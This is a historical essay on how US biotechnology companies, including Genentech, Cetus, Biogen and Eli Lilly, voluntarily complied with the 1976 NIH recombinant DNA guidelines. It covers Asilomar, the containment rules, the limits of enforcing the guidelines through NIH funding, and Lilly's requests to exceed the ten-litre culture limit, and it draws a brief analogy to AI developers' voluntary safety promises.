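# Biotechnology companies' voluntary compliance with the NIH recombinant DNA guidelines, and what it implies for AI developers

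## The NIH guidelines and the companies they did not bind

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA. They applied only to research that NIH paid for. Several companies were about to use the same techniques to make drugs with private money, and no federal law required them to follow the guidelines, but most of the industry said it complied. Like the biotechnology firms of the late 1970s, the companies that now train the most capable AI models belong to a young industry and have made safety promises that are largely voluntary.

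### From the first deferral to Asilomar

Recombinant DNA (rDNA) is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a living cell will copy it. A biologist isolates DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts both samples with a bacterial enzyme that leaves matching ends, so that fragments from each can join when mixed. One of the pieces, the vector, comes from a virus or from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The vector carries the foreign piece into a host cell, most often the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As the host multiplies, its descendants inherit the foreign DNA, and this population of identical cells is called a clone. If the bacteria also make the protein that the foreign gene codes for, they can be grown in tanks to produce proteins such as human insulin. Nobody had done this by 1976, when NIH's draft environmental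 impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, still described such uses as speculative.

Academic scientists were the first to call off an experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), by the historian of science Doogab Yi, the instructor of a summer course she attended pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer gene, and Berg's laboratory dropped the plan. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined DNA from two plasmids and got bacteria to copy the result. Boyer announced this at a research meeting that June, and attendees voted to write to the National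 Academy of Sciences about the hazards.

The Academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its members published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes of a type they did not already have, and linking the genes of animal viruses to plasmids. They asked for care, but not a halt, in experiments with other animal DNA. They asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter. Twenty-one months later Boyer co-founded a company to exploit the technique, so at least one of the new firms had a founder who had agreed to the deferral.

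In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated hazard, and that scientists should leave the most dangerous experiments alone for the time being, but nobody had the power to enforce this agreement. It was an example of conditional restraint, which means holding back from an activity until stated safety conditions are in place, then proceeding under them.

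NIH had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. RAC met in San Francisco straight after Asilomar and proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations until it could write more detailed guidelines, which took the rest of the year. Many people wrote in to criticize a draft of July 1975, most of them because they thought it was too lax. In December the members compared three versions, voted item by item, and sent the result to Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director. He insisted on a public hearing, held in February 1976, and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

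### What the guidelines required

Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute who had co-chaired the 1973 meeting, wrote a digest of the rules for working scientists. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explained that the rules combined two kinds of barrier.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and good microbiological practice. At P2, access was limited during experiments, and staff used a safety cabinet for any work likely to produce a fine spray. A P3 laboratory was separated from public corridors and drew its air inward, and staff handled all open vessels in cabinets. P4 was a sealed, maximum-security facility with airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air, of the type that already existed for the most dangerous natural germs.

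Biological containment relied on hosts and vectors that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 with ordinary vectors. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the host or the vector genetically and show in laboratory tests that the inserted genes would almost never survive elsewhere. EK3 required them to show the same in animals, including humans, and in other relevant environments. NIH had to certify each EK2 and EK3 system before anyone could use it at that level. By January 1977 it had certified a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

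The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a level on both scales, and the more closely the source of the DNA was related to humans, the higher the levels. Cloning a random mixture of DNA fragments from a plant required P2 and EK1, provided the plant was neither pathogenic nor toxic. The same experiment with bird DNA required P3 and EK2. With primate DNA, it required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 host existed, so the experiment needed a P4 laboratory, and the country had very few. An investigator who first purified the wanted fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could lower one of the two levels by one step. The scheme affected commercial plans because anyone who followed the rules needed a P4 laboratory to clone the natural human insulin gene.

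NIH ruled out six classes of experiment altogether, at least for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease agents and cancer viruses;
- cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinus toxin;
- making plant pathogens more virulent or able to attack more species;
- releasing any organism with rDNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, where this could spoil a drug's usefulness;
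- growing more than ten litres of culture with rDNA known to make harmful products, unless RAC approved an exception.

A university biologist could accept most of this list, but the ten-litre limit and the ban on release were harder for a business, which makes products in bulk and may want to sell organisms for use outdoors.

Under the guidelines, the scientist in charge of a project estimated its hazard and proposed the containment. A committee at the institution, at first called a biohazard committee and later an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), certified that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. The NIH panel that judged the grant application was to assess the containment independently, and the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities (ORDA), the NIH staff office for the guidelines, was to clear the award before NIH released any money. Hard cases went to RAC.

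### Why a funding condition stopped at the company door

NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. It issued them under the sections of the Public Health Service Act that deal with research, and the 1976 document stated that a laboratory that broke the rules would lose its NIH grants and contracts. That was a serious threat to a university group living on federal money, but a company with no NIH money would lose nothing that NIH controlled. Fredrickson later wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines were not regulations, which have more of the force of law, and that their verbs "tended to be 'shoulds'".

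When NIH officials considered leaving the Asilomar recommendations in place and doing nothing more, they noted that a scientist who ignored the recommendations faced no sanction, and they predicted that the high level of voluntary compliance would decline over time. Fredrickson recalled that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were already "losing their hold on the scientists". These officials were defending their decision to issue guidelines, so their judgements deserve some caution. But they were also the people closest to the matter, and their doubt that academics' promises would hold for much more than a year makes it harder to treat the later conduct of companies as proof that promises suffice.

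Extending the guidelines to research funded by other federal agencies was fairly easy. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said that the guidelines would apply to their grantees. Privately funded research was harder to cover. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could bring all rDNA research in the country under the guidelines, but Congress considered a dozen bills and passed none. A few states and towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made their own rules, but elsewhere companies could choose whether to comply.

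NIH hoped from the beginning that companies would comply voluntarily. It met representatives of industry, and in its 1976 statement it reported that non-federal groups would "voluntarily comply with reasonable guidelines designed to be applicable to their specific needs". This promise was conditional, and the firms themselves would decide whether the guidelines were reasonable and fitted their needs. Singer wrote a few months later that people expected extensive voluntary compliance from the private sector. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, told Congress that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily, but she gave no count and did not say how anyone had checked.

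### The companies

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. They wanted to use bacteria to make human hormones. Their first success was somatostatin, a small hormone they made in 1977 mainly to show that the method worked. Insulin followed in 1978. NIH had named insulin as a prime candidate for this in its 1976 statement, because patients depended on insulin from animals and a shortage seemed likely.

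Cetus, in Berkeley, was a few years older. It began by improving the microbes that drug makers use to produce antibiotics, then moved into rDNA, where its aims included making interferon, an antiviral protein. Cohen, who did not join Genentech, advised Cetus. A group of European and American scientists, including Walter Gilbert of Harvard, started Biogen in Geneva in 1978. Biogen also worked on interferon, along with a hepatitis B vaccine.

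Eli Lilly was an established drug company in Indianapolis and the main American seller of insulin, which it extracted from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. It wanted human insulin made by bacteria, both to sell and to protect its business from competitors who might develop it first. It signed a contract with Genentech in 1978, after Genentech's scientists and their collaborators had produced the protein. Lilly had factories and a long relationship with federal drug regulators that it could not risk damaging, while Genentech at that point had little besides its scientists and their method.

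At first, Genentech barely had a laboratory of its own. Its first money from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, $100,000 in 1976, paid for insulin work in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF. In February 1977, Boyer approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California, about a contract to build an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines may therefore have applied to Genentech's early experiments, in which case following them was not voluntary.

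At UCSF, compliance with the guidelines was not voluntary, or not in any way that a sensible scientist would have relied on. Boyer's cloning research had developed with federal money. Yi quotes a 1975 letter in which John Morrow, one of Boyer's collaborators, asked how Boyer and Cohen could patent work that NIH had mainly funded. The university also treated the guidelines as binding on insulin research, and its administrators investigated a suspected breach in another UCSF laboratory in 1977. The 1976 guidelines covered NIH-supported research, so an experiment funded entirely by Kleiner Perkins arguably fell outside them. But it would have been rash for a laboratory with NIH grants to risk its funding on that distinction.

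City of Hope's obligations are less clear. Synthesizing DNA chemically did not count as an rDNA experiment under the 1976 definition, which covered only joined molecules able to multiply in a living cell. Linking the synthetic gene to a plasmid and putting it into bacteria did count, but the guidelines bound the hospital only if NIH was supporting that work. Genentech's contract was privately funded. On the text alone, the hospital could have done a good part of the project without any obligation to NIH.

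Genentech's early conduct is weak evidence of what a company does when nobody can punish it. If Boyer's group followed the guidelines in 1976 and 1977, it did so inside a university with federal grants. Better evidence has to come from firms working in their own buildings with their own money.

### The guidelines loosen

Evidence of compliance also has to come from the right years, because the rules that companies said they were following changed. Within six months of the guidelines' publication, Fredrickson thought they plainly needed revising. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who considered it improbable that K-12 could turn into an epidemic germ. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, and arguments over due process kept the text practically frozen for two and a half years. The first revision added a procedure.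 NIH would publish each proposal at least thirty days before a RAC meeting, RAC would debate it in open session, and the director would decide. Changes then came quickly. The table draws on Johnson's dated list and, for the first row, also on Fredrickson's account.

| Revision | What NIH relaxed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 (in force 2 January 1979) | Exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless, lowered containment for others, and handed some discretion back to research institutions |
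| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some experiments in *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies; many K-12 investigators now had to notify only their IBC, not NIH |
| November 1980 | Lowered physical containment for further host cells and changed the notification rules again |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines |
| April 1982 | Required advance review, by NIH or an IBC, for certain experiments only; compliance stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

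The last row records a compromise. In April 1981 RAC took up a proposal from two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice and abolish all penalties for ignoring them. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982, after months of competing drafts, RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH money. The Baltimore and Campbell proposal would have put universities in roughly the position companies had been in since 1976. Most of RAC was not ready to do that, even though by then the committee thought the risks were much smaller than it had once feared.

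The loosening made compliance much easier for companies. By 1982 the NIH guidelines no longer applied to most work in the most common host, so a firm's promise to follow them did not restrict that work. The same promise in 1977 could have meant finding a P4 laboratory, or waiting for NIH to certify a plasmid while a rival went ahead. The hardest test of voluntary compliance therefore ran from June 1976 to the end of 1978, and somewhat longer for products that needed large cultures. Did firms restrain themselves when doing so put them at a disadvantage, and if so, why?

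## What a volunteering company agreed to do, and how many did

For the first three and a half years of the NIH guidelines, companies that wanted to comply had no formal way to sign up. NIH created one in January 1980, a year after the first major relaxation of the rules took effect. Every official count of complying companies therefore dates from the period of looser rules, and nobody kept a register in the earlier years, when compliance could have been most burdensome.

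### The informal years, 1976 to 1979

In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), Talbot, then deputy director of one of the NIH institutes, explained that the original guidelines did not mention the private sector. A company could still equip a laboratory to the required level and appoint a committee to review its experiments. But NIH had no formal procedure for checking that committee, recording the company's projects or certifying a host and vector the company had developed. If the company later stopped following the rules, outsiders might not find out.

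NIH consulted companies again when it revised the guidelines in 1978. Fredrickson and his staff met drug firms to discuss their problems with the draft. This gave firms some chance to influence rules that did not bind them. It probably made promising compliance easier and less of a sacrifice.

Meanwhile, federal officials were looking for a way to bind the companies. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to explore every means of getting all researchers to follow the guidelines. Ford replied that he was creating an interagency committee, which came to include about 25 federal bodies, with Fredrickson as chairman. Fredrickson (1977), in *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, reported its legal findings to a National Academy of Sciences forum. A subcommittee of regulators and their lawyers had asked whether existing law could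 impose at least four requirements on all rDNA research, whoever paid for it:

- review by an institutional committee before the work began;
- compliance with the containment standards and prohibitions in the guidelines;
- registration in a national registry;
- enforcement through monitoring, inspection and some form of sanction.

The committee found that no law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all rDNA research. The Occupational Safety and Health Act gave the government broad authority over workplaces, but only limited access to many laboratories, and it did not cover self-employed people. The Toxic Substances Control Act probably covered most rDNA molecules as chemicals, but it did not require registration of small quantities used for research. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had petitioned the health department to use Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act,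 which covered only organisms that cause communicable disease in humans. Officials would have had to assume that rDNA research could cause such disease, and even then the section did not protect plants, animals or the wider environment. The committee accepted that agencies could try to regulate under these laws, but expected serious legal challenges.

*Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government paper on a patent scheme, described another approach. The government could process companies' patent applications faster and, in return, ask applicants to certify that they complied with the guidelines "either in whole or in part".

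Of the four requirements, the registry would have been the most useful for judging the companies' later claims, because it would have shown how many firms were doing rDNA work. But the committee had made registration subject to safeguards for proprietary interests. Francine Simring of the environmental group Friends of the Earth raised this condition at the forum, and she took it to mean that companies might not have to register their projects at all. Fredrickson answered that the committee was discussing the issue and would deal with it fully. Congress did not pass a law, so companies never had to register.

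Fredrickson told the forum that NIH was not a regulatory agency and had no intention of becoming one. He thought it would be inappropriate for NIH to inspect laboratories and enforce standards it had helped set. He took the same position at a RAC meeting in June 1980, when NIH was already accepting voluntary registrations from companies.

In reply to a question at the same forum, Fredrickson said that the federal agencies on the committee were probably responsible for at least 90% of the country's rDNA research. That would leave 10% or less for companies and all other privately funded laboratories. His estimate is the nearest thing to a measure of the private sector's size in these years, but it was rough, and nobody could check it without a registry. If it was about right, company compliance concerned only a small part of the research in early 1977, although that part was the most likely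 to move on to large-scale production.

### Signing up from January 1980

NIH published proposed revisions to the guidelines in November 1979 and the final text on 29 January 1980. The final text included Part VI, "Voluntary Compliance", which RAC and the interagency committee had endorsed. On the day it appeared, Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required companies to notify the government of their rDNA work, but Congress did not act on it.

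Talbot listed what a company could do under Part VI. It could send NIH the names of its IBC members, and NIH would verify that the committee met the requirements. It could also register experiments, ask for clarification of the guidelines, and apply for certification of a new host and vector. NIH agreed to protect the commercial information companies sent in.

Fourteen years later, NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) still included a section on voluntary compliance, Section IV-E. NIH "encouraged" companies and individuals whom the guidelines did not otherwise cover to follow their standards and procedures. A scientist working alone was to join an institution with an approved committee. The guidelines also set out detailed terms for companies.

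A volunteering company first needed an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Since the 1978 revision of the guidelines, every IBC had needed at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. By 1994 the terms for companies made clear that these members still counted as outsiders if the firm paid them to serve on the committee. NIH also modified its conflict-of-interest rule so that a firm's employees, but not the outside members, could vote on a project in which they had a direct financial interest, provided that they had not worked on the project and did not expect to. An employee who owned shares in the firm could therefore help to approve a colleague's experiment that might raise the value of those shares. NIH probably made this change because a small firm that paid its scientists partly in stock would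 have struggled to find any disinterested employees. But the change weakened the committee as a check, and the guidelines did not guarantee the outside members a majority.

NIH then checked the committee's membership against its own requirements. This could reveal that a firm had left out the community members, but not whether the committee met often, asked hard questions or ever turned down a project.

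Once it had a committee, the company handled most projects itself. The committee, rather than an NIH panel, was to independently assess the containment that the scientist in charge proposed. The November 1980 revision had already moved nearly all responsibility for monitoring compliance from NIH to the committees. This meant trusting local committees even at companies, which, unlike universities, had no grants to lose.

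In 1994 a few kinds of experiment still required approval from NIH as well as the committee, and the most sensitive also required RAC review. A volunteering company was to submit these experiments, and any request for an exemption, through the same channels as a university. It could also propose a host and vector for certification. By then the guidelines' section on voluntary compliance no longer had a separate provision for registering experiments. Most university experiments did not need to go to NIH either.

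A company had signed no contract, so it could stop following the guidelines whenever it liked, and there was no procedure for withdrawing. Anyone could report a breach to ORDA and to the institution concerned. The institution was then supposed to act, generally through its IBC, and send ORDA a full report. The penalties still applied only to institutions with NIH money, though NIH could now also require those institutions to get its approval before starting any rDNA project.

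However, a company could lose its freedom to withdraw by taking an NIH grant for rDNA research. By 1994, institutions, including private firms, that received even a small amount of NIH support for rDNA research had to follow the guidelines in all their rDNA research, including work they paid for themselves. The 1976 rule had been considerably narrower.

Compared with the four requirements of 1976, the voluntary scheme offered companies a form of committee review, containment standards and, at first, a place to register experiments, but it gave NIH no power to enforce them against firms that received no federal money.

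### Trade secrets and open meetings

A company that wanted to comply fully might have to tell NIH things that its competitors would like to know. To get a weakened host certified, for example, it had to submit data on the host's survival for RAC to approve. A company's choice of organism and vector could be a valuable secret.

Trade secrets were hard to protect at RAC. Members of the public could attend its debates and speak. After the 1978 revision it had 25 voting members, at least six of them chosen for knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. By 1983, representatives of 15 federal agencies also attended without a vote. NIH had adopted these arrangements to answer complaints that molecular biologists were writing their own rules in private. They worked well for that purpose but gave companies a good reason to submit as little as possible. In his review of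 the 1978 revision, Fredrickson said that NIH's limited ability to protect proprietary data submitted to RAC remained a problem.

Much of the difficulty came from the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but government officials, not the company, decided whether a document qualified. Another statute made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and it also applied to RAC members because they counted as special government employees.

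The 1994 guidelines also let a company mark the items it considered secret. If someone requested those items, NIH would ask for the company's views, and if it still decided to release them, it would give the company 15 days' notice. The director could shorten the notice period if the public or the environment faced an imminent hazard. Before publishing a notice about a company's host or its request for an exemption, NIH would consult the company on the wording.

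A company worried about disclosure could also ask for a ruling before it submitted any documents. It would lend them to ORDA, which kept them apart from its own files and made no copies while an information officer decided whether they would be open to the public. The company could then let NIH keep the documents or ask for them back, in which case the government would retain no copies or summaries. The ruling was only the officer's judgement at the time, so a favourable one did not guarantee permanent secrecy.

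These terms probably brought in some information that companies would otherwise have withheld. They also made compliance harder for anyone outside NIH to judge, because a firm could show NIH a plan, learn that the public might see it, and withdraw it, leaving no copy in the files. Simring had worried in 1977 that protection for proprietary interests would let companies avoid registration, and the voluntary scheme did not require them to register at all. Companies could fairly point out that they lost much more than a university did when a rival learned of their plans.

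### The proposal to make the rules voluntary for everyone

In April 1981, about a year after NIH opened the formal route, RAC took up the Baltimore–Campbell proposal to make the guidelines voluntary for universities too. The proposal would have kept the list of prohibited experiments but lowered the physical containment for most other work.

According to Johnson, the working group that opposed the plan, led by Susan Gottesman, suggested that NIH remove the detailed rules on who must sit on an IBC. This would have mattered particularly to companies, because IBC membership was the main thing NIH checked about them. That September Baltimore offered a compromise, which RAC reworked into a draft that replaced all the prohibitions with an admonition not to clone toxin genes or give organisms drug resistance they did not already have. NIH published this draft on 4 December 1981 and, three days later,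 a rival version from Gottesman that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH money. RAC chose Gottesman's version the following February, and NIH's acting director accepted it.

The vote did not change companies' legal position, but the Baltimore–Campbell plan would probably have changed what their promise meant. In 1981, a firm that followed the NIH guidelines could tell investors, neighbours and Congress that it followed the same rules thousands of university scientists had to obey. If the plan had passed, the guidelines would have become a code that nobody had to follow. The rules on committee membership also survived, and in 1994 NIH still expected companies' committees to include outside members.

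### How many companies took part

The best figure comes from Talbot, who wrote in the summer of 1983 that 51 companies had registered their committees with NIH. He worked for NIH, which had a procedure for verifying that each committee met its membership rules. The number is fairly good evidence that companies were willing to do something. By then NIH had exempted most research in *E. coli* K-12, so a firm that cared only about its convenience might not have bothered to recruit two outsiders and send their names to NIH.

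Talbot did not say how many companies were doing rDNA work, so the share that had registered is unknown. NIH had no complete list of these companies because no law required them to register. The 51 that did register would be 85% of 60 companies, but only about a third of 150. Talbot also did not say how many had registered in each earlier year, so it is unclear whether companies registered right away in 1980 or only after the rules became easier to follow.

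The number of registered companies is also an imperfect measure of voluntary compliance. It would miss a company that followed every rule in its laboratories but never sent NIH a list of committee members, and it would include one that registered a committee and ignored it. Some of the 51 may also have had little choice. A few states and towns had made the guidelines mandatory, including Berkeley, where Cetus was based, and other firms may have held NIH grants that required compliance. The number that registered without a legal obligation could therefore be well below 51.

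Johnson's 1982 statement to Congress that most industries had decided to comply is weaker evidence, although it sounds stronger. She gave no count, and she wrote of "industries", not companies, so she may have meant either that most firms complied or that most of the sectors using the technique, such as drugs and chemicals, had come out in favour of the guidelines. A decision to comply is also only an intention. Her claim may well be true, since it fits NIH's account of companies coming forward and she had no obvious reason to flatter them. But Talbot's figure cannot confirm it without a total, and her statement should not count as independent proof that companies followed the rules in their laboratories.

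Two years later, the news report *Watch on human experiments* (1984) said that the rules legally bound only those who received federal research money, but that "industry" had voluntarily agreed to follow RAC's procedures. This was background to a story about RAC's plans to review experiments on human subjects and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. The reporter did not say how many companies had agreed, which ones, or who had agreed on their behalf. The change from "most industries" to "industry" may reflect a real increase in support, or the reporter may simply have shortened the phrase.

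In *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared the rules in six countries to see whether any country's companies had a commercial advantage. Private laboratories in the United States, Japan and France seemed to have one, because they were free to drop safety measures they thought unnecessary. The office judged this advantage "probably illusory". It wrote that industry saw compliance as being in its own interest and that there had been "no publicized evidence" of noncompliance.

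That absence of evidence means more if a breach was likely to become public. The office reported that IBCs did nearly all the monitoring of rDNA work in the country, and a company's IBC was made up largely of people with an interest in keeping trouble quiet. A breach might still have come out if an outside member complained or an employee left for a competitor and talked. Years without a publicly known breach are therefore some evidence of compliance, but weaker evidence than if independent inspectors had been visiting the laboratories.

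By then, most companies probably had little reason to cheat. According to the office's other figures, more than 85% of American rDNA work took place at the lowest containment levels, where the guidelines were easy to comply with. That figure includes universities, so the share in industry may have been different.

By the end of 1980 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal body that researches dangers at work, had inspected several manufacturers to learn whether production with rDNA put workers at risk. It was also planning a joint project with the Environmental Protection Agency to assess the equipment that firms used to control such risks. These visits are the closest thing to an independent check in the official record of the period, but they did not audit compliance with the NIH guidelines. Nor could the institute have made the guidelines mandatory, because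 the law that established it let the Secretary of Labor act against recognized hazards and significant risks, and the dangers of most rDNA work were still hypothetical. NIH examined individual company projects most closely when firms asked permission to grow more than ten litres of culture.

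## Company requests to exceed the ten-litre limit

A company could follow most of the NIH guidelines by equipping a laboratory and choosing its experiments carefully, but it could not supply a drug market from ten-litre batches. To produce larger batches and still comply, a manufacturer had to ask NIH for an exception and wait for the answer, although no federal law required it to do so. Eli Lilly made the first such request in June 1979, three years after the limit took effect.

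### Where the limit came from

The ten-litre limit reflected the size of ordinary laboratory equipment. *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (Johnson, 1983) said that ten litres was probably the most an experimental laboratory could conveniently process in its centrifuges, the machines that spin bacteria out of the liquid they grow in. Irving Johnson, vice president of research at Lilly's laboratories (not the Johnson who briefed Congress in 1982), thought the limit unreasonable. Drug companies already grew microbes in much larger tanks and were used to containing them. He complained that Asilomar had included too few people from industry, and that few of the scientists there imagined anyone growing recombinant bacteria on a large scale. According to him, nobody had suggested that a larger culture of a safe organism would carry more risk.

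The 1976 guidelines gave a safety reason for the limit, which was that organisms are normally more likely to escape as the scale increases. The expected number of escaping bacteria is the number in the tank multiplied by the fraction that get out. A dense culture of *E. coli* holds around a billion cells per millilitre, so ten litres contain about 10^13 cells and 2,000 litres about 2 × 10^15. If one cell in a trillion escaped, about 10 would get out of the smaller tank and about 2,000 out of the larger one. A sealed steel fermenter should leak a smaller fraction than glassware on a bench, but the fraction would have to be 200 times smaller to keep the number of escapes the same. The number of escapes doesn't matter if the bacteria are harmless, so Irving Johnson's argument depended on the evidence that K-12 with an insulin gene was safe, which scientists still disagreed about in 1979.

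The 1976 guidelines applied the ten-litre limit only to recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, but by 1979 both Lilly and its critics treated it as the limit for recombinant DNA work in general, including insulin.

Companies could not manufacture insulin under that limit. According to *Cloning Insulin*, an article on Genentech's website, making one pound of insulin took 8,000 pounds of pancreas from 23,500 animals, and Lilly needed 56 million animals a year to meet growing American demand. Those figures imply about 2,400 pounds of insulin a year, or a little over a tonne. The table compares the limit with the volumes Irving Johnson gave for Lilly and with a typical laboratory flask.

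| Vessel | Volume in litres | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory flask | 1 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Largest culture allowed without an exception | 10 | 1 |
| Lilly's first permission, October 1979 | 150 | 15 |
| Lilly's second permission, 1980 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Lilly's production fermenter, by early 1983 | about 38,000 (10,000 gallons) | about 3,800 |

Lilly also needed large tanks for some of its safety tests. To find out whether traces of bacterial protein would contaminate the drug, Lilly's scientists grew the production strain on a large scale with the insulin sequence removed, then purified the culture in the normal way, so that anything left at the end had to be contamination. They recovered small amounts of bacterial material, which provoked an immune response only when given with a powerful immune stimulant. Lilly could not have run this test at a realistic scale under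 the ten-litre limit.

### Lilly's two applications

When Genentech and Lilly announced human insulin on 6 September 1978, they had bacteria that made the hormone in a laboratory but no process for making it in bulk. Genentech had hoped to manufacture insulin itself. Thomas Kiley, who was Genentech's lawyer, recalled in *Transcript of a Research Interview* (2013) that this would have meant building a plant, taking the drug through the FDA and hiring a large sales force, which would have cost more than the company thought it could raise from venture capitalists. Genentech left manufacturing to Lilly in return for royalties and milestone payments, so Lilly had to deal with the ten-litre limit for insulin.

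Genentech and Lilly went on working together. On 20 December 1978, Michael Ross of Genentech wrote to Ed Smithwick of Lilly about insulin purification (letter in the appendices to Yansura 2002, *Senior Scientist at Genentech*). At this stage, both companies ran multiple ten-litre fermentations to produce insulin's two protein chains, which their chemists then joined.

Lilly applied to RAC for an exception in June 1979. RAC recommended approval in September, and a month later Fredrickson gave Lilly permission to use 150-litre containers. Lilly was still making very little insulin. One of the early batches that followed, made in Indianapolis for laboratory and toxicology studies, came to 605 milligrams, and another, made by a Lilly team in England for the first British tests in people, came to 753 milligrams. A patient who injects 40 units a day uses about 1.4 milligrams, so the English batch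 would have lasted one patient about a year and a half. Under its contract with Lilly, Genentech could end the agreement if Lilly made even one gram of insulin to drug-manufacturing standards with microbes from another source, because, as Kiley explained, nobody would make a gram that way without meaning to make much more.

In 1980 Lilly asked NIH to let it work with volumes of 2,000 litres. Irving Johnson called this a major step towards production, and NIH examined it more closely than almost anything else a company did voluntarily. Lilly submitted detailed engineering specifications for its equipment and monitoring systems, and its operating procedures. RAC representatives and NIH officials then visited the plant to see how Lilly would contain the bacteria. Fredrickson had said in 1977 that NIH should not inspect laboratories. The Lilly visit came close to an inspection, but NIH could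 make it only because Lilly wanted its request approved and agreed to the visit.

RAC members had to keep some company proposals confidential, which made those proposals harder for outsiders to judge. A critic who objected to large cultures in general might not know what equipment or organism a particular firm planned to use.

The repeated ten-litre batches suggest that Lilly and Genentech did not grow larger cultures for insulin before NIH allowed it. Running many small fermentations is slow and laborious, and a firm secretly using a 150-litre tank would have had little reason to do it. Irving Johnson's dates also place the larger volumes after the permissions. But he was a Lilly executive writing after the drug had succeeded, and the plant visit preceded only the second permission, so no outsider checked what happened in 1978 and most of 1979. The insulin batches are also not evidence about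 Genentech's other projects.

Genentech would soon need large tanks of its own. Under a contract with the Swedish firm KabiGen, it kept the right to sell human growth hormone in North America, and Kiley recalled that it planned to make the hormone itself. It could not rely on Lilly's permission, because Lilly's request to NIH was for insulin.

Irving Johnson claimed that Lilly had restrained itself once before. He wrote that its scientists had begun work on joining DNA before 1972 and that, after the Berg committee's letter of 1974, they halted it until the Asilomar meeting was over. If so, an established drug company stopped work because a group of academics asked it to. But Johnson did not describe the halted project, and Lilly probably gave up little by pausing early research with no product in sight.

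### The objection of January 1980

Some critics thought NIH should not be granting exceptions at all. On 21 January 1980, while NIH was inviting public comment on large-scale projects, the Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research (1980), a campaign group based in New York, sent its views to Patricia Roberts Harris, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH. The Coalition's advisory council included the Nobel laureate George Wald and Sheldon Krimsky, who was also a lay member of RAC. The letter's typed signature is "Francine Robinson, executive director", but the letterhead lists Francine R. Simring in that post and the typist's reference uses the initials FRS. The signatory was almost certainly the Francine Simring who had questioned Fredrickson about the registry in 1977.

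Her case against lifting the limit rested partly on recent experiments. She cited evidence that recombinant DNA could survive for four days in sewage and in the human gut, that pure DNA from polyoma, a tumour virus, could infect mice, and that some products of gene splicing caused tumours in laboratory animals. The first finding was relevant to a factory, because bacteria that survive for days in a sewer have time to pass their DNA to other bacteria, but it did not show that the DNA would do any harm. The other two findings came from work with polyoma. They were better evidence against relaxing the rules for virus research than against making insulin, because Lilly's bacteria carried a human hormone gene and no tumour virus.

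She was on firmer ground in pointing out that nobody had studied the risks of large-scale production. A factory would grow great quantities of bacteria that made hormones or interferon, and she worried about allergic reactions and autoimmune disease if people were exposed to them. Before NIH considered any exceptions, she wanted it to investigate:

- what would happen when large quantities of recombinant organisms went into drains and sewers;
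- how the hormones and other active proteins affected people and the environment;
- whether wild strains of *E. coli*, and bacteria that live without oxygen, behaved differently from the weakened laboratory strains.

If the results were reassuring, she would have let large projects go ahead on three conditions. Companies would have to show that the cloned material was harmless, test their waste to make sure that every organism in it was dead, and monitor their workers' health. She too was proposing conditional restraint, but with more conditions than NIH. By the time she made this demand, Lilly had already had permission for 150 litres for about three months.

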